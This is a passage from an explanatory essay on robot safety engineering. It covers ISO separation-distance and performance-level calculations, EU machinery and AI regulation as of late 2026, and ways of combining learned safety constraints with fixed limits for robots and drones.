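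*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates this distance for a small robot arm. The person moves at 0.8 m/s and the arm at 0.3 m/s, and the arm takes 0.08 s to react and another 0.15 s to stop. In those 0.23 s the person covers 18.4 cm. The arm covers 2.4 cm before it starts braking and about 2.3 cm while it brakes. With 8 cm for $C$ and 2 cm for each of the two measurement errors, the total is about 35 cm.

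The figure most open to dispute is the person's speed, which the researchers chose because the workspace was small. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning sensors such as light curtains, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). For the same arm, the distance becomes 53 cm at 1.6 m/s and 63 cm at 2 m/s. Anyone who doubts one of the numbers can change it and see how the limit changes. It would be hard to dispute in this way any one of the 20 weights in the constraint that students taught Xie and colleagues' simulated drone.

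The formula gives a simple estimate of a backward reachable tube. If the person is closer than $S_p$ and keeps approaching at the assumed speed, the robot may no longer be able to avoid contact. As with the car, the limit depends on the brakes. If wear doubles the arm's stopping time, $S_p$ increases from 35 cm to 49 cm.

A planner can solve the formula for $v_r$ to get the robot's maximum allowed speed at each distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). With a walking person and braking at 2 m/s², the arm above could approach at about 0.71 m/s from a metre away and at 0.27 m/s from half a metre. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the rule into a barrier function, which predicts the smallest gap that would occur while the robot stops.

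### How rarely a safety function may fail

The distance protects people only if the scanner that measures it works. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, therefore defines five *performance levels*, each with a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job. The last column of the table shows how many hours without a dangerous failure it would take to demonstrate, by testing alone, that the rate is no higher than the upper end of the range.

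| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

The level a function needs depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. When the injury could be serious and people are often exposed, the function needs level d if they could probably avoid the hazard and level e if they could hardly avoid it. The old edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d.

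The last column comes from a short calculation. If failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This equals 5% when

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. Showing at that confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours would require running one robot for 342 years without a dangerous failure, or a thousand robots for 125 days.

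Manufacturers rarely wait that long and instead combine parts whose failure rates they already know. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the machine detects every fault within eight hours, the second channel will almost never fail before someone repairs the first. The main danger is a single cause that disables both, such as a flooded cabinet. If 2% of failures have such a cause, the pair fails about once in five million hours, which meets level d.

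A second copy of a learned constraint doesn't protect against mistakes in what was learned. If a robot has wrongly learned that a soup bowl can safely tilt by 20 degrees, the copy will contain the same mistake. Two separately trained constraints might make different mistakes, but someone would have to show that they do.

### What tens of corrections can support

In the drone game of Xie and colleagues, a trial succeeded after six flights in a row without a collision. Even if those flights had been an independent test of a finished constraint, they would only show with 95% confidence that the drone crashes on less than 39% of flights. For the 35 clean simulated runs of Nath and colleagues, the corresponding limit is about 8% of runs. If each run had lasted a minute, that would be a limit of about five failures an hour, five million times the highest rate that level d allows.

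Conformal miss rates don't close this gap, because certifying a rare failure that way also takes a very large number of runs.

The corrections are evidence about which constraint the person wants, and the convergence theorem gives a number of corrections after which the robot will have found it, if the theorem's assumptions hold. Neither the corrections nor the theorem gives a rate of failure per hour. In the engineer's procedure, teaching the robot is closer to writing the safety function than to validating it, so the function would still have to be validated. Any correction after that changes the constraint, so hours of testing under the old parameters may no longer count.

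The comparison also makes specified limits look slightly better than they are. A performance level describes how reliably the equipment does what the engineer specified, and its failure rate mostly reflects random hardware faults. It doesn't cover a badly chosen number in the distance formula. If someone runs at the arm at 3 m/s, the arm needs 86 cm to stop in time, so even a perfectly reliable scanner set to 53 cm won't prevent contact. Engineers deal with such errors through reviews, testing and experience of past accidents, without assigning them a rate. A learned constraint could run on the same reliable hardware, but it lacks a stated reason for each of its numbers that a reviewer could challenge.

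### The law at the end of 2026

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It covers a robot arm in a factory or a restaurant, but excludes aircraft and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. Many household appliances are excluded too, so a domestic robot might not be covered.

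For most machines, the manufacturer may assess compliance itself. But six categories always need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of them concern machine learning. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The other is machines with such a system built in, where only that system needs outside assessment.

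The assessor is a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a government. The manufacturer can have it examine a sample machine, approve the company's whole quality system, or check each machine. Under any of these options, the notified body cannot examine a constraint that the robot will learn from a customer a month later, so it would have to judge the whole range of constraints the robot can learn.

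A robot that goes on learning its safety function after the sale clearly belongs in one of these categories. It is less clear whether a constraint that a manufacturer learns in the factory and then freezes does too. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a reading that considers what the system can do as well as when it learns, which could include frozen models. The European Commission is preparing a guide that might settle the matter, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, reports that the Commission guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions.

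The regulation's technical requirements matter at least as much as the choice of assessor. The European Union requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the machine's "learning phase". In the method of Xie and colleagues, a person can loosen the constraint by telling the robot to go on. A manufacturer could allow this only if every constraint within the person's reach were safe. The car's restricted box of parameters is an example, because no correction could teach the car to stop too late. (The regulation doesn't apply to cars, but the same reasoning works for a robot trolley.)

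Other requirements bear on learning from people. Foreseeable human errors, such as pressing the wrong key, must not lead to hazardous situations. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. If software performs its safety functions, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data are kept for a year. An emergency stop may back up other protective measures but not replace them, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on the user's stop button to make up for an incompletely learned constraint. Where relevant, the machine should communicate what it is about to do, which would help people correct a plan while it is still safe.

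The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, originally placed a second set of requirements on such machines. Under a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but adds that much depends on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing ones apply on their own.

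The amendment also clarifies that a system used only for convenience or similar purposes is not a safety component under the AI Act, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned preference for a robot to keep a bit farther away could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, but a learned constraint that keeps hot soup off a diner probably could not.

Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover AI in safety functions. TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI technology by how well existing safety methods can handle it, and classifies uses of AI by how much they influence a safety function. These uses range from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI that the engineer has separated so thoroughly that it can't affect the function. In between are systems that affect it indirectly, for example by making a robot approach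 people so often that the protective stop has to act more frequently. The report contains no requirements, but its follow-up from ISO and IEC, TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

Neither gives a manufacturer the legal advantage of a *harmonised standard*, which is that a machine built to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. As of August 2026, EUROGIP found no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. The new ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard in September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive.

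### Hazards that nobody listed

A specified limit can only protect people from hazards that someone thought of. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, as its rule requires, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. An engineer could write a rule about cords, but homes contain a great many other combinations of objects.

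A limit may also need to depend on what happened earlier. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later somebody asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record might even list it as cleaned. A limit that depends only on what the cameras show at that moment can't prevent the robot from staining the chair.

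These examples are thought experiments, but Tsai and colleagues also cite tests of a four-legged robot that inferred rules from camera images and turned them into boundaries. In 30 trials, the remaining failures occurred because the robot misinterpreted the scene or misplaced the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This is a small test of one system, but it suggests that better enforcement alone would not have helped.

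Many specified limits also rely on the robot being safe once it stops. A household robot that stops while holding a full pan over a child is not safe. Humanoid robots have a related problem because they need to keep balancing. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the sensor meant to keep people away from the robot. The paper therefore presents its separation distance as a worst case based on measurements and does not claim that the distance is certified.

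Even when someone has thought of the hazard, a fixed limit may not suit the people involved. A robot waiter 53 cm from a diner could stop before hitting them, but the diner might still find it far too close. In a small kitchen, requiring the same distance could keep a robot from handing anyone a cup. For contact, ISO 10218 instead allows *power and force limiting*, in which a robot may touch a person if the force or energy of the impact stays below a threshold for that part of the body, though a bump that gentle can still spill hot tea.

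Human feedback helps with some of this, because someone who sees the cord can object before the pitcher falls, without having written a rule about cords. But Xie and colleagues' robot can learn to avoid the cord only if one of its features represents it. Otherwise it may learn to stay farther from pitchers, which would not have helped.

### Rules that a robot has to see

Some rules that are easy to state in words are very hard to write as a formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Do not point a knife at a human". In its method, experts write the rule, and the robot learns to recognise the things the rule mentions.

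For a rule about fragile objects near the edge of a table, a neural network estimates from an image how likely a cup is to be fragile and how likely it is to be near the edge. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, the system multiplies them and gets 0.72 for "fragile and near the edge". If there are several cups, it uses a smooth version of the maximum, so one fragile cup near the edge is enough to trigger the rule. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, people can label only whether a scene obeys the rule, and training adjusts the network's estimates for the individual terms.

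Ye and colleagues assume that the rules come from experts, because they think the responsible institution should decide what is acceptable. Errors are easier to trace in a constraint built on such rules than in one made entirely of learned weights. If the robot ignores a cup at risk, an engineer can check whether it failed to recognise the cup as fragile or misjudged its distance from the edge.

However, a label for the whole rule doesn't fully determine its parts. The network could swap its scores for "fragile" and "near the edge" and still get 0.72, because their product is the same in either order. The error might appear only when another rule uses one of the terms by itself. Experts can also write a good rule that the robot fails to apply because it doesn't detect the knife. A laser scanner has to detect people too, but engineers can state its reliability much more easily than that of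 a network that judges fragility.

### A fixed limit around the learned one

Engineers can combine the two kinds of constraint by requiring every plan to satisfy both:

$$g_{\text{fixed}}(\xi)\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\theta(\xi)\le 0$$

The learned constraint can only add restrictions to those the fixed constraint already imposes. Suppose the robot waiter must always stay at least 53 cm from people while moving at 0.3 m/s, and it has learned that one diner prefers 1.2 m. Mistaken corrections might teach it that 20 cm is fine. It would then come as close as 53 cm, which would annoy the diner but still leave the robot room to stop.

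For this hazard, the combined system keeps whatever guarantee the fixed limit had, under the same assumptions about walking speed and brakes. Learning can't weaken that guarantee as long as the protective stop works independently of the planner and the planner's learned part can't switch it off. The controller should treat the learned constraint as soft, since otherwise a new correction could leave it with no allowed plan. Keeping the fixed limit separate from the learned constraint also fits the rule against unsafe changes during the learning phase.

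The fixed distance does not prevent spilled soup. If the robot has learned how to carry a bowl only from corrections, the learned constraint is the diner's only protection against spills. An engineer can cover part of this hazard with a crude fixed limit. When a robot accelerates at 1 m/s², the surface of the soup tilts by about 6 degrees, which raises it by 1 cm at the edge of a bowl 20 cm wide. Sloshing can raise it further. A fixed cap on acceleration, together with a rule to leave 3 cm free at the top, would prevent many spills without any learning. The robot could then learn from people when to be gentler still. Nobody has written a fixed limit for the cord around the pitcher, so safety there depends on the learned constraint or on someone noticing in time.

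*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) puts fixed limits around a learned controller that makes a humanoid copy human movements. The paper shows why the limits need to be outside the learned part. Designers often train such controllers to keep the robot from hitting itself, but in simulation one controller still made the robot hit itself when copying a person crossing their arms. Giving the controller a corrected movement to copy did not always prevent this, because it didn't follow the movement exactly.

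In another test, the humanoid made a karate chop towards a table that was not part of its training. When the researchers corrected only the movement it was copying, its hand overshot the limit. A filter on the final motor commands kept the hand clear without retraining the controller. But Morton and colleagues let the filters relax their constraints when no solution exists, and they describe the resulting guarantee as soft, so a fixed limit doesn't automatically provide a hard guarantee.

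Learning can also help engineers choose a fixed configuration. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), cameras record where people stand around a robot. The method uses these records and the required safety distances to propose a new layout of protective zones, and compares it with the old one for cost, working speed and use of space. The robot slows as a person crosses the outer warning zone and stops if they enter the inner zone. The records influence where the zones are, but the robot does not relearn its limits as it works.

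### Learning only when to step in

Another option is to fix the boundary and let people teach the system how early and how strongly to react as the robot approaches it. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* does this for a pilot who feels the system's warnings as forces through the controls. The safe set is $h\ge 0$, and the safety controller requires

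$$\ddot h\ \ge\ -k_1h-k_2\dot h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin $h$ changes and $\ddot h$ is the rate at which $\dot h$ changes. The system learns only the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. It can learn different gains for different kinds of obstacle, since a pilot may want an earlier warning near pedestrians than near a wall.

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and $h$ is its distance from the wall in metres. With $k_1=1$ and $k_2=2$, the controller starts to require braking at 4 m, and at 3 m it requires a deceleration of 1 m/s². If the pilot's edits reduce $k_1$ to 0.5 and the wall stays where it is, the controller requires braking from 8 m, and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² at 3 m.

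Even with the boundary fixed, some pairs of gains are unsafe. With $k_1=4$ and $k_2=2$, the controller does not start braking until the drone is 1 m from the wall. If the drone then brakes only as much as the inequality requires, it hits the wall about 0.6 s later at 1.1 m/s. In this example, requiring $k_2^2\ge 4k_1$ prevents the crash, provided the drone starts far enough away and can brake as hard as the controller commands. An engineer therefore has to restrict the gains that the system may learn, much as the car's parameters had to be restricted to a box.

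In the pilot's system, even well-chosen gains don't guarantee safety. The controller's safe command only determines the force the pilot feels, and the drone still follows the pilot's input. If the pilot keeps pushing against the force, the drone can hit the wall.
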